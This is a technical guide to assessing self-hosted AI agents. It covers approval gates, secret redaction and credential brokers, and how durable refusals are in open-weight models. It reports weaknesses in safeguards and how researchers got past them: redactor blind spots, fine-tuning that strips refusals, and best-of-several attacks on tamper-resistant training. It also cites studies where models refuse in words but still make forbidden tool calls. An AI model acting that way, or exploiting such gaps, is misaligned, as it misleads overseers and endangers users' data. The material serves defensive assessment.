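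People who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%, even though the model had referred all seven overreaching actions to them. Those who set their own rules blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and when prompted they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for individual approval and 46.1% for the group with the model's help.

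Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, because the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes and the group that approved most readily saw fewer prompts than the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps having written rules made people feel they had already made the important decisions, though Yan didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. The difference between the rules group and the individual-approval group held up after statistical correction, but the difference between the rules group and the model group did not. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.

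Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts in everyday use. This rate alone doesn't show approval fatigue, though people often cite it as evidence. If only one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.5%. To identify fatigue, a researcher would need to know how many of the accepted requests were harmful.

The evidence that people switch prompts off is better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session and accepted the risk to avoid them. Because the sample consists of reports, it can't be used to estimate what share of all users switch prompts off.

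*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. That may be enough for a programmer, but someone who uses an agent to book travel learns little from it. Claude Code and some other products show more information, such as a file before and after a change, but these previews don't help much with a shell command that has effects outside the file.

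### A worked example with 1,000 requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. This proportion is an assumption, chosen so that harm is rare but not negligible. The table shows how many harmful requests would run, on average, under different reviewers.

| Reviewer | Share of harmful requests missed | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests that run, out of 5 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 995 |
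|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired person | 80% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 4 | 10 |
| Person approving each action | 40.4% (Yan) | 5.9% (Yan) | 2 | 59 |
| Careful expert | 5% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 0.25 | 10 |
| Claude Code's fast filter alone | 6.6% (Anthropic) | 8.5% (Anthropic) | 0.3 | 85 |
| Claude Code's full classifier | 17% (Anthropic) | 0.4% (Anthropic) | 0.85 | 4 |

The classifier does much better than the tired person under these assumptions. A person would have to catch more than 83% of the harmful requests to match it. Even if the classifier's true miss rate were 30%, near the top of the range consistent with 52 cases, it would let through 1.5 harmful requests, while the tired person would let through four. The careful expert beats both, but would have to stay careful for more than two hours to review 1,000 requests at the pace of Yan's participants, who spent about eight seconds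 on each action when they approved every one.

Adding a person to a classifier can let more harmful requests run if each block becomes an approval prompt instead of being final. If the classifier passed each request it blocked to someone who approved harmful requests as often as Yan's second group did, about 2.8 of the five would run, and the person would have approved almost half of the requests the classifier had correctly blocked. Hermes's smart mode limits this effect because the second model denies clearly dangerous commands itself and refers only uncertain ones to a person.

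The rates come from different tasks, and no study has compared these reviewers on the same requests. Anthropic's 52 actions were real cases of an agent doing too much, while Yan's were invented and often mild. The example also assumes that nobody is trying to get a harmful request approved. An attacker who can keep rewording an injected instruction would look for requests that the reviewer misses, so the average rates would no longer apply. Even without an attacker, the classifier would let a harmful action through about once in every 1,200 requests, and a busy agent could make that many quickly. Backups and limits on the agent's access therefore still matter, even with a good reviewer.

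### A harmless test of the gate

An assessor can check Hermes's gate with a made-up word and a disposable folder.

1. Record the Hermes version, where commands run, the current approval mode, any session bypass and the contents of the permanent allowlist.
2. Add a temporary deny rule for a made-up word, with a wildcard on each side, and ask the agent to print the word with its terminal tool. The agent should receive an error marked BLOCKED. Remove the rule afterwards.
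3. Start a new session in manual mode. Create a folder that contains one empty file, and ask the agent to delete the folder and its contents with a shell command. Hermes should show its own approval prompt. Choose "deny", then check that the folder is still there.
4. Ask again and leave the prompt unanswered. After 300 seconds, or the time set in the configuration, Hermes should deny the command and the folder should remain.
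5. Restore the original mode.

The deny rule works in every mode and inside containers, so the second step only shows that terminal commands pass through the gate. The later steps test the prompt and require manual mode, because in smart mode the second model may classify deleting an empty test folder as harmless. These steps show that the prompt works when someone turns it on. The mode recorded at the start shows whether it was on before the test.

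If no prompt appears, the permanent allowlist may already cover recursive deletion, the command may have run in a container, or the agent may have used a different tool. A chat message from the model asking whether to go ahead is not the gate's prompt. If the folder disappears after a denial, denying the prompt does not block the command, either because of a fault or because someone has changed the code behind it.

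The assessor can use the same folder for OpenClaw but should first read the policy that applies on the host, because OpenClaw does not prompt for approval by default.

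## Checking how secrets are handled

An approval gate does little to protect a password or an access key, because copying one damages nothing. A shell command that only prints a file matches nothing on Hermes's published list of dangerous patterns, so it runs without a prompt even if the file contains the operator's keys. Secrets need other protections, which an assessor can find by tracing one key through the system.

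### One key's path through Hermes

Suppose an operator gives Hermes the API key for a hosted model. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* tells operators to keep such keys in a file in Hermes's own folder, separate from ordinary settings. Hermes loads the key into its environment and sends it with each request to the provider. The key can also end up elsewhere by accident, for example when the agent investigates a failed connection and a command prints the key along with the error.

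| Place | Does redaction act there? | What else limits exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | No | File permissions; the file tools refuse to read it |
| Hermes's process environment | No | Hermes withholds many variables from the programs it starts |
| Tool output | Yes, before the text enters the conversation | Nothing |
| Model context | Only on text that arrived as tool output | The user can avoid typing secrets |
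| Request to the provider | No separate step documented | The operator's choice of provider |
| Chat message | Yes, for recognisable secrets | The model can repeat only what its context contains |
| Log | Yes, for recognisable secrets | File permissions |
| Session database | Not on commands, which stay as the agent ran them | File permissions |
| Network request by a tool | No | An approval check on some uploads |

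The session database is easy to overlook. When Hermes suggests allowlist entries based on past commands, it masks credentials in the examples it prints, but according to Nous Research, the database still holds the original commands. A key included in a command can therefore stay on disk even when the logs appear to contain no secrets.

Nous Research describes masking for tool output and logs but not for user messages, so the provider would probably receive in full any key that a user pastes into the chat. If Hermes later switches to a fallback provider, the new provider would receive the conversation too. OpenClaw offers a safer route. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets*, the agent can request a credential, the operator enters it in a protected form, and the agent receives only a reusable handle.

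### Masking text that looks like a key

Many services start their keys with a fixed string of characters. The redactor code that Nous Research publishes for Hermes searches for about 40 of these prefixes, as of a July 2026 copy. It also checks places where secrets usually appear, such as after a label like "password", in the login header of a web request, or inside a database address. In logs, Hermes masks short secrets completely but keeps the first six and last four characters of longer ones, so that a developer can tell two keys apart.

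With these partial masks, an agent that read a key from a configuration file could write the shortened version back, and the next login would fail. Hermes now replaces keys in file contents with a marker that nobody could mistake for a working key.

The code also deliberately leaves some secrets unmasked to avoid damaging legitimate text. It doesn't mask most tokens in web addresses, because the agent may need to follow a login or download link that contains one. In source code it ignores labels, because programmers often use harmless names such as MAX_TOKENS. A password there gets through unless it has a recognisable beginning. A password in the middle of an ordinary sentence can get through too. Nous Research concedes that someone trying to get a secret out can defeat the redactor.

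Hermes reads the redaction setting only at startup, so a command the model runs mid-session cannot switch masking off. If masking is off, Hermes logs a warning when it starts. An assessor can look for this warning, although someone who edits the code can remove it.

### Why documents disagree about the default

Hermes briefly made masking opt-in. The release notes for version 0.12.0 of 30 April 2026, copied in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.4.30* (2026), attribute the change to the redactor mistaking harmless text for keys and corrupting code changes and data sent to other services.

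Version 0.13.0, released a week later, masked secrets by default again, and Nous Research listed this change among eight highest-priority security fixes. The release also began masking secrets in logs that users upload to get help with a fault. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* lists masking among the protections active on a fresh installation.

Material that describes masking as optional is therefore accurate for version 0.12.0 but out of date for later versions. An installation from that week may still have masking off if nobody has updated it or its configuration explicitly turns masking off. The 0.12.0 notes also use a different name for the setting than the current documentation, so a configuration line that seems to turn masking on may have no effect. Testing the installation is more reliable than reading the file.

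### Withholding credentials from other programs

Masking acts after a secret has appeared in text. A stronger method keeps the secret away from programs that don't need it. A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, so without a filter every shell command would receive all of Hermes's keys.

According to Nous Research's documentation, Hermes filters environment variables differently for each kind of program. For shell commands on the host, it removes the variables on a list of its own secrets, such as provider keys and messaging tokens. For its code-execution tool, it removes any variable with a word like KEY, TOKEN or PASSWORD in its name, then passes on only those whose names start with an approved prefix. A database password that the operator uses for other work would not be on the shell filter's list, so shell commands could apparently still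 read it.

Some skills need a credential. When the agent loads a skill that declares a variable, Hermes makes that variable available to shell commands and scripts without asking the operator. It rejects such declarations for its own provider keys and gateway tokens.

The documentation is inconsistent about which secrets a Docker container holds. The security page states that a container receives no host environment variables by default, but Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* states that the container normally holds the operator's real provider keys. The pages may describe different versions, or the second may assume that the operator has forwarded the keys. An assessor can check an installation by listing the names of the environment variables inside its container.

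Filtering variables also doesn't protect secrets stored in files. Hermes's file tools block reads of its own key file and common project files that hold secrets, but the terminal runs under the same operating-system account and can print those files. By default, shell commands also use the operator's normal home folder so that programs such as git and cloud clients can find their usual logins, which means the agent can access every login stored there.

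When a shell command prints a file that usually holds secrets, current versions of Hermes mask the values that follow labels like "token". If a command sends the file elsewhere without printing it, there is no output to mask. Hermes therefore has a separate check that asks for approval when curl or wget, two common download programs, would upload a credential file or a variable with a secret-sounding name. Like the approval gate's other pattern checks, this check doesn't apply inside containers or when approvals are off.

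Plugins, skills and hooks that run inside Hermes's own process can read whatever Hermes can, including keys in memory. This is why the policy says credential filtering "is not containment". Nous Research's *Bitwarden Secrets Manager* describes how Hermes fetches keys from a password vault and turns them into environment variables. The vault makes keys easier to store and replace, but Hermes still holds them while it runs, so code inside its process can still read them. A single access token unlocks all the keys, and the operator can set it never to expire.

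### A broker that adds the key on the way out

The strongest of the three methods gives the agent a stand-in token instead of the real key. A separate program, called a broker, replaces the token with the key when a request goes out. Hermes can use a broker called iron-proxy for commands that run in a Docker container.

A program in the container sends its request to iron-proxy on the host, with the stand-in token in place of the key. Iron-proxy checks that the destination is on an allowlist, which by default contains only model providers. It then decrypts the request, inserts the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it. Iron-proxy can decrypt the request because Hermes configures the container to trust certificates that iron-proxy issues. A stolen token is useless without access to that proxy. If the operator has enabled the broker but it isn't running, Hermes by default refuses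 to start the container.

The broker is off by default and covers only Docker. It cannot handle Amazon's cloud keys, which programs use to sign each request, or Google service-account files, which programs use to create temporary tokens. If those credentials are in the container, they are the real ones, and Hermes only shows a warning. The broker keeps the model key away from commands in the container, but Hermes still holds the real key and uses it for its own calls to the model, which come from the host.

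OpenClaw uses a similar method. It ties each stand-in to particular destinations and refuses to forward any stand-in it doesn't recognise. OpenClaw warns that an agent running commands directly on the host can still read files there, so the method also needs a sandbox.

Another weakness of brokers is that an approved service may send the key back to the agent. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates a broker by having Claude Code send a placeholder to an echo service, which repeats whatever it receives. The reply contained the real key, which proves that the broker had substituted it for the placeholder. If the agent read that reply, as the demonstration suggests, the real key entered its context, contrary to Infisical's claim that Claude only ever had the placeholder. An operator can reduce this risk by allowing each key to go only to the service that issued it.

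A broker also doesn't check what a request is for. It would attach a valid key to an injected request to delete data or spend money through an approved account, even though the attacker never saw the key.

### What a local model changes

With a local model, no model provider sees the conversation, and there is no provider key to leak. Nous Research says Hermes sends no usage data to its makers either. Information can still leak through anything else the agent is connected to.

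If people talk to the agent through a messaging app, its replies travel through that app's servers, and web searches go to outside companies. If the operator hasn't configured a search service and no keys for one are present, Nous Research says Hermes rotates searches among the free services of Exa, Parallel, Firecrawl and Keenable. Searching for an error message that contains a token would send the token to one of them. Even if the main model is local, the fallback model and the second model that reviews commands may be hosted.

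Secrets can also leave the machine through monitoring services, which collect records of what an agent did, including its tool output. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a service that masks secrets by default, but only when the records arrive, so a hosted copy of the service receives the secret before masking it. Grafana Labs' *PII and secrets redaction* describes masking in the program that sends the records. This can stop the secret from leaving the machine, but developers have to turn it on.

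For a local installation, the inventory therefore needs a row for every outside service the agent uses. Limits on outgoing network traffic can block some of these connections.

### Why a small miss rate adds up

Recall is the share of exposed secrets that a redactor catches. Nous Research publishes no recall figure for Hermes, so the 95% used here is an assumption. If secrets appear in tool output 50 times, a redactor with 95% recall will miss an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them. If the exposures are independent, the chance of no leak is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

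| Recall | Exposures | Expected leaks | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.25 | 77% |

The last row shows the benefit of withholding credentials. Cutting exposures from 50 to 5 helps more than raising recall from 95% to 99%, and it doesn't require a better redactor.

Real exposures are correlated, because a pattern-based redactor treats the same key in the same format the same way every time. If all 50 exposures were of one key in one format, the redactor would catch all of them or none. With a 95% chance that it recognises the format, the expected number of leaks would still be 2.5, but the chance of no leak would be 95%. Most installations probably fall between this case and full independence, with a few formats that always leak. A test can find those formats, so it is more useful than an average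 recall figure.

### Leaks in AI-assisted code

The best available measurements are counts of secrets in public code. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, searches public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) for leaked secrets. It found about 28.65 million in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). Of the commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

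The rise in the total is weak evidence about AI agents. GitGuardian (2026) also reports that public commits grew by 43% in 2025, which implies that the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The comparison between 3.2% and 1.5% is more relevant, but it doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. People who use it may be less experienced, start more new projects or make larger commits, any of which could raise the rate. A person also usually decides whether to publish the code, and GitGuardian notes that the human factor is important.

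These counts exclude secrets in private logs, chats and model contexts, which GitGuardian cannot scan. They therefore don't measure how often Hermes or OpenClaw exposes a key while it runs.

Leaked keys also stay usable for a long time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the credentials that had worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% a year later. An operator who deletes a leaked key from a log therefore also has to revoke it at the issuer.

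### Testing with a dummy key

An assessor can check most of this path with invented values, so that a failed test exposes nothing.

1. Record the Hermes version, the redaction setting, where commands run and which outside services the agent uses. Check the startup log for a warning that redaction is off.
2. Invent two values that have never worked anywhere. Give the first the beginning and length of a real vendor's key, and make the second a random string with no known beginning. On a company machine, warn the security team, because the first value may set off a leak scanner.
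3. Put both values, without labels, in a text file in a disposable folder. Ask the agent to read the file with its file tool and then with a shell command. Hermes should mask the first value, and the second will probably appear in full.
4. Put the second value in a disposable project's secrets file, after a label such as "token". The file tool should refuse to read it. A shell command will probably succeed, but current versions should mask the value in the output.
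5. Start Hermes with an extra environment variable that has TOKEN in its name and a dummy value. Ask the agent to list the names of its variables, without their values, first from the shell and then from the code-execution tool. The second list should not include the dummy. If commands run in a container, check the names there too.
6. Ask the agent to print the first value with a shell command, so that the value appears in both a message and a command. Then search the logs, the chat history, the session database and any monitoring service for the middle of each value, because partial masks keep the ends.
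7. Delete the test files, the extra variable and the test session.

The assessor should check the recorded tool output as well as the agent's reply, because a model may decline to repeat something that looks like a key even when it has received the whole value. The full value from step 6 will probably be in the session database, which stores commands as the agent ran them, but it should not appear in the logs.

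If the first value appears unmasked in step 3, masking is off or the code differs from the original. The assessor should check the version and configuration, which can explain why masking is off, before suspecting a modified program. If only the second value appears unmasked, Hermes is behaving as documented. Operators whose services issue keys without a recognisable prefix should repeat step 3 with a dummy key in that format.

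An operator can test a broker by giving it a dummy key instead of the provider's real one and sending a request from inside the container. The provider will reject the dummy key, but iron-proxy's log should record the substitution, and a search of the container should find only the stand-in token. A second request, to a destination not on the allowlist, should fail before it leaves the host.

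## Checking the model's refusals and how well they resist removal

A refusal, such as a model declining to repeat the dummy key, may disappear when the operator changes the model or its instructions. An assessor should therefore find out where an installation's refusals come from before relying on them.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from a provider's filters, the model's trained weights or instructions in the prompt. Filters are programs, often smaller models, that inspect requests and replies on the provider's servers and can block either. The developer trains refusals into the weights at a late stage, by teaching the model to decline certain requests. Prompt instructions are text that the framework or the operator puts before the conversation, such as a rule not to open personal records without permission.

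| Source | Does it remain with a local model? | Who can change it | What the session record should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's filters | No | The provider | An error or standard notice from the provider |
| Trained weights | Yes | The developer; for open weights, anyone with a copy | A reply that declines, usually with no tool call |
| Prompt instructions | Yes | The operator and the framework's developers | A reply that declines, sometimes with a mention of the rule |

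Running the model locally removes only the provider's filters. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer cannot moderate, monitor or restrict the use of a model once its weights are public. Building protection into the weights is then one of the few options the developer has left. An operator can run a filter on their own machine but can also switch it off.

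A company that hosts an open-weight model may add its own filters, so the inventory should record where the main model and each fallback model are hosted.

The session record also shows whether a request met a refusal or a tool rejection, a distinction Nous Research makes for Hermes. After a tool rejection, the model may explain the failure in words that read like a refusal. If the record contains a tool call followed by an error, something outside the model stopped the action. If there is no tool call, the model declined or the provider blocked the request. An assessor can separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt by sending the same test requests once with the installation's instructions and once with a neutral prompt.

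### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Most refusal tests score only a model's written reply, but an agent can do harm through a tool call even when that reply contains a refusal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe a February test of this with six models. They gave each model simulated tools for tasks such as querying patient records and managing passwords, then asked it to do things it should not do. Many of the requests used known tricks for getting round refusals. A program checked each run for forbidden tool calls.

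With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Much of Claude's lead came from making no tool calls at all, which it did in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A good score on such a test may therefore mean only that the model rarely uses tools, which would not reassure an operator whose agent uses them constantly.

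The share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% when the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and fell to 16% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. An operator can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially without changing its weights, and a framework update that rewrites the built-in instructions could do the same by accident.

Even with the safety instruction, 219 runs across the six models, or about 5%, contained both a refusal and the forbidden action. With the instruction to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. The model may sometimes have used the call to gather information before refusing, but on a real system the call would already have taken effect.

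Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the models with a control that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted about as many forbidden calls with the control as without it, though the study could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. With ordinary instructions, the control still cut the share of runs in which the model obtained and repeated personal data by 6 to 31 points. A control in code can therefore work even when it doesn't change what the model attempts.

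The test was strict. In four of its six subject areas, it counted any call to a tool that read data as forbidden, because the tool's description included a warning that the data was sensitive. The program also flagged 3.8% of runs in which the user made a permitted request, and 14.2% of such runs for DeepSeek. Newer models have since come out, so the figures are more useful as evidence of the gap between what models say and what they do than as a guide to choosing a model now.

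Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the same gap in five open-weight models that an operator might run locally. They wrote a chat version of each harmful request and other versions for a model with tools. They then counted how many of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The last two columns of the table compare a neutral prompt with one that added safety reminders.

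| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools | Same, neutral prompt | Same, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused. A chat test alone would miss this difference. Of 384 harmful requests, Qwen refused about 289 in chat and then made an unsafe call for about 150 of those. Safety reminders nearly closed the gap between chat and tool use for Gemma but did almost nothing for Mistral, so an operator who changes models cannot assume that the old instructions will still work.

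Command R used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, which makes it look safest in the table, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The tool versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions did not, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named tools with requests that only described a goal, and found a significant difference for just one of their six models. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gap, although they tested different models. Gupta and colleagues also used a very simple framework without memory or planning. Neither study shows how often a refusal would fail in Hermes or OpenClaw, which use different instructions and tools.

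### How easily refusals in open weights weaken

Research from 2023 and 2024 established that a small amount of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can undo the model's refusals. It also found that this can happen by accident, when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless material for an ordinary purpose. Those papers are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have newer models and defences to test.

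Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered version kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model with weakened refusals will seem less capable in other ways.

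Refusals can also hide what a model can do. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%. Some of the gain came from the extra training, but the original zero gave no information about the model's knowledge.

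Training a model to refuse requests does not remove its ability to fulfill them, which stays in the weights. An attacker who fine-tunes away the refusals therefore gets a working model without having to rebuild that ability. To make protection last, researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove or to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

### Training a model to resist tampering

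*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). Its main version aims to block a model's knowledge about weapons. The method first scrambles the model's internal processing of text about weapons, so that the model can no longer use what it learned. Further training then makes the scrambling hard to reverse.

In the 2025 conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues say that an attacker could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. They tested 28 simulated attackers and up to 5,000 steps. They described TAR as the first method to withstand such thorough testing, though one form of fine-tuning in their own results largely broke it.

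Qi and colleagues retested the published model on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers indicate knowledge relevant to weapons. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the other brought accuracy back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random elements, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy.

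The original figures were accurate, but each came from a single run. An attacker can keep trying and use the best result, so a defence that holds on average may still fail. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in another defence, Representation Noising. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

They also found that the first published version of TAR had hidden some of the knowledge without removing it. When they asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%, with no change to the weights. A second version fixed this, but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

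The protection also damaged the rest of the model. The table compares the original, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the second TAR version.

| Test | What it measures | Original | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 18.8% |

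The last two rows show that TAR made the model answer other kinds of harmful requests more often. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have overwritten some of Llama's existing refusals. Adding TAR's protection also removed nearly all the model's ability in school mathematics, whereas OpenAI's altered gpt-oss kept its score on hard science questions after losing its refusals. If this contrast holds more widely, developers have little reason to ship such defences, and attackers can remove refusals with little loss of ability.

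Qi and colleagues think the approach can still be useful, since a defence can make attacks harder without being unbreakable. They compare such a defence to a safe, which may be rated to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim of tamper resistance should likewise state which alterations the developer tested, how many times, and how much the protection reduced the model's other abilities.

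Attacks that involve no fine-tuning are also worth testing. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that well-known attacks of this kind could succeed against models with defences against fine-tuning. On three benchmarks, the share of successful attacks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Given that range, some defences evidently did much better than others.

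*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is too narrow a standard for self-hosted models. Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls its prompts and internal calculations as well as its weights, and may find those easier to interfere with. When a developer claims that a model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, most of the operator's options therefore remain untested.

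Kuo and colleagues give a reason for these failures that applies to many defences. A model trained on most of the internet already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge, and an attacker only has to extract it.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. One version removed all of these, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

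The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about those threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with earlier protections. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text.

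Filtering training data lasts longer than training a model to refuse because it leaves much less knowledge for an attacker to bring out. Fine-tuning away a refusal only has to change when the model uses what it knows, and a few examples can be enough. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to supply the facts and train the model until it learns them.

The 10,000 steps are still a modest computing barrier. The attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and a few thousand more steps would have needed little extra computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The public dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset covers only related knowledge that is relatively harmless. They do not know how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

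For an agent, the more serious weakness is that a filtered model can use information it reads. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions about biological threats, with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. An agent that can search the web or open files can bring the missing information into its context. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds less in such cases, because the person could have run the same search. But an agent can also read, compare and apply many sources, and their questions did not test that ability.

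Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using an abstract about biological threats, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. No combination of methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The models in the experiment were also small, had no training in following instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The multiple-choice tests measured whether a model recognises a fact, not whether it could carry out a project. The result is strong evidence that filtering can keep a narrow body of knowledge out of a small model, but weaker evidence about the large models that people run as agents.

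### Why filtering helps less with ordinary skills

Filtering has worked less well against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier models whose developers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data. These models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because these come from a small number of documents, while a willingness to insult someone or go along with a bad request can arise from almost any text. Their hypothesis fits the results so far.

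Most of the harm an agent can do on its operator's machine is closer to the second kind. A model needs only ordinary programming skills to delete a folder, copy a customer database or send a thousand emails. The commands for this appear throughout manuals, tutorials and public code. A filter that removed them would also remove most of what makes the model useful as an agent, and the operator could restore them by giving the agent a manual.

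OpenAI's study supports the same conclusion for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises to estimate the worst that an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could do with it. The training brought little improvement. The released model had never refused these exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. A model that gets better at long tasks of any kind would probably get better at attacks too, even without more training on hacking.

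OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related material in some of gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This suggests that a partial reduction achieves little, though the two models may also differ in other ways. It doesn't show what thorough filtering would do in a model of that size, because half of a large body of text may still contain most of its facts, often several times over. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document.

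After the additional training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most tests and about level with, or slightly above, the best open models of the time. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights, so it had an interest in the outcome, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, took part in some of the biology tests. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. The comparison dates from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level even if no single release appears to matter.

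### Comparing a model with its published original

To check whether the model in an installation still refuses as its developer intended, an assessor needs the same version of the original model and a public refusal benchmark, which is a fixed set of harmful requests with rules for scoring the answers. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI both measure the share of requests that the model answers harmfully. The check is most useful when the weights differ from the published files, or when the operator allows access only to the running model.

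Qi and colleagues' comparison of Llama before and after TAR is a good example to follow. They ran both versions on the same benchmarks, repeated each test five times and reported the uncertainty. They also tested general abilities and found damage that refusal scores alone would not have shown.

Everything except the weights should stay the same. Both models should receive the same instructions, because a few sentences changed GPT-5.2's behaviour by more than 50 points. They should also use the same chat format, because changing only the format shifted the first TAR model's accuracy by about 20 points. Randomness settings, weight compression and the scoring method can matter too. The models should ideally be tested outside the agent framework first, then again with the installation's own instructions. If the two models match in the first test and the installation refuses less in the second,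 its instructions are the likely cause.

A person or a program has to judge whether each answer is a refusal. Gupta and colleagues used one language model as the judge and checked it against another on 538 examples, and the two agreed on 97.4% of them. An assessor should also read a sample of the answers, because a judge may count nonsense as a refusal, which would make a damaged model look safe. The assessor should test harmless requests in the same way, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

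Suppose both models receive the same 400 harmful requests. The original answers 88 (22%) and the installed copy answers 128 (32%). The most informative requests are the 60 on which they differ, where the copy alone answers 50 and the original alone answers 10. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, those 60 should split about evenly, and in 95% of such tests each model's share would fall between about 22 and 38. A split of 50 to 10 is therefore very unlikely to be chance.

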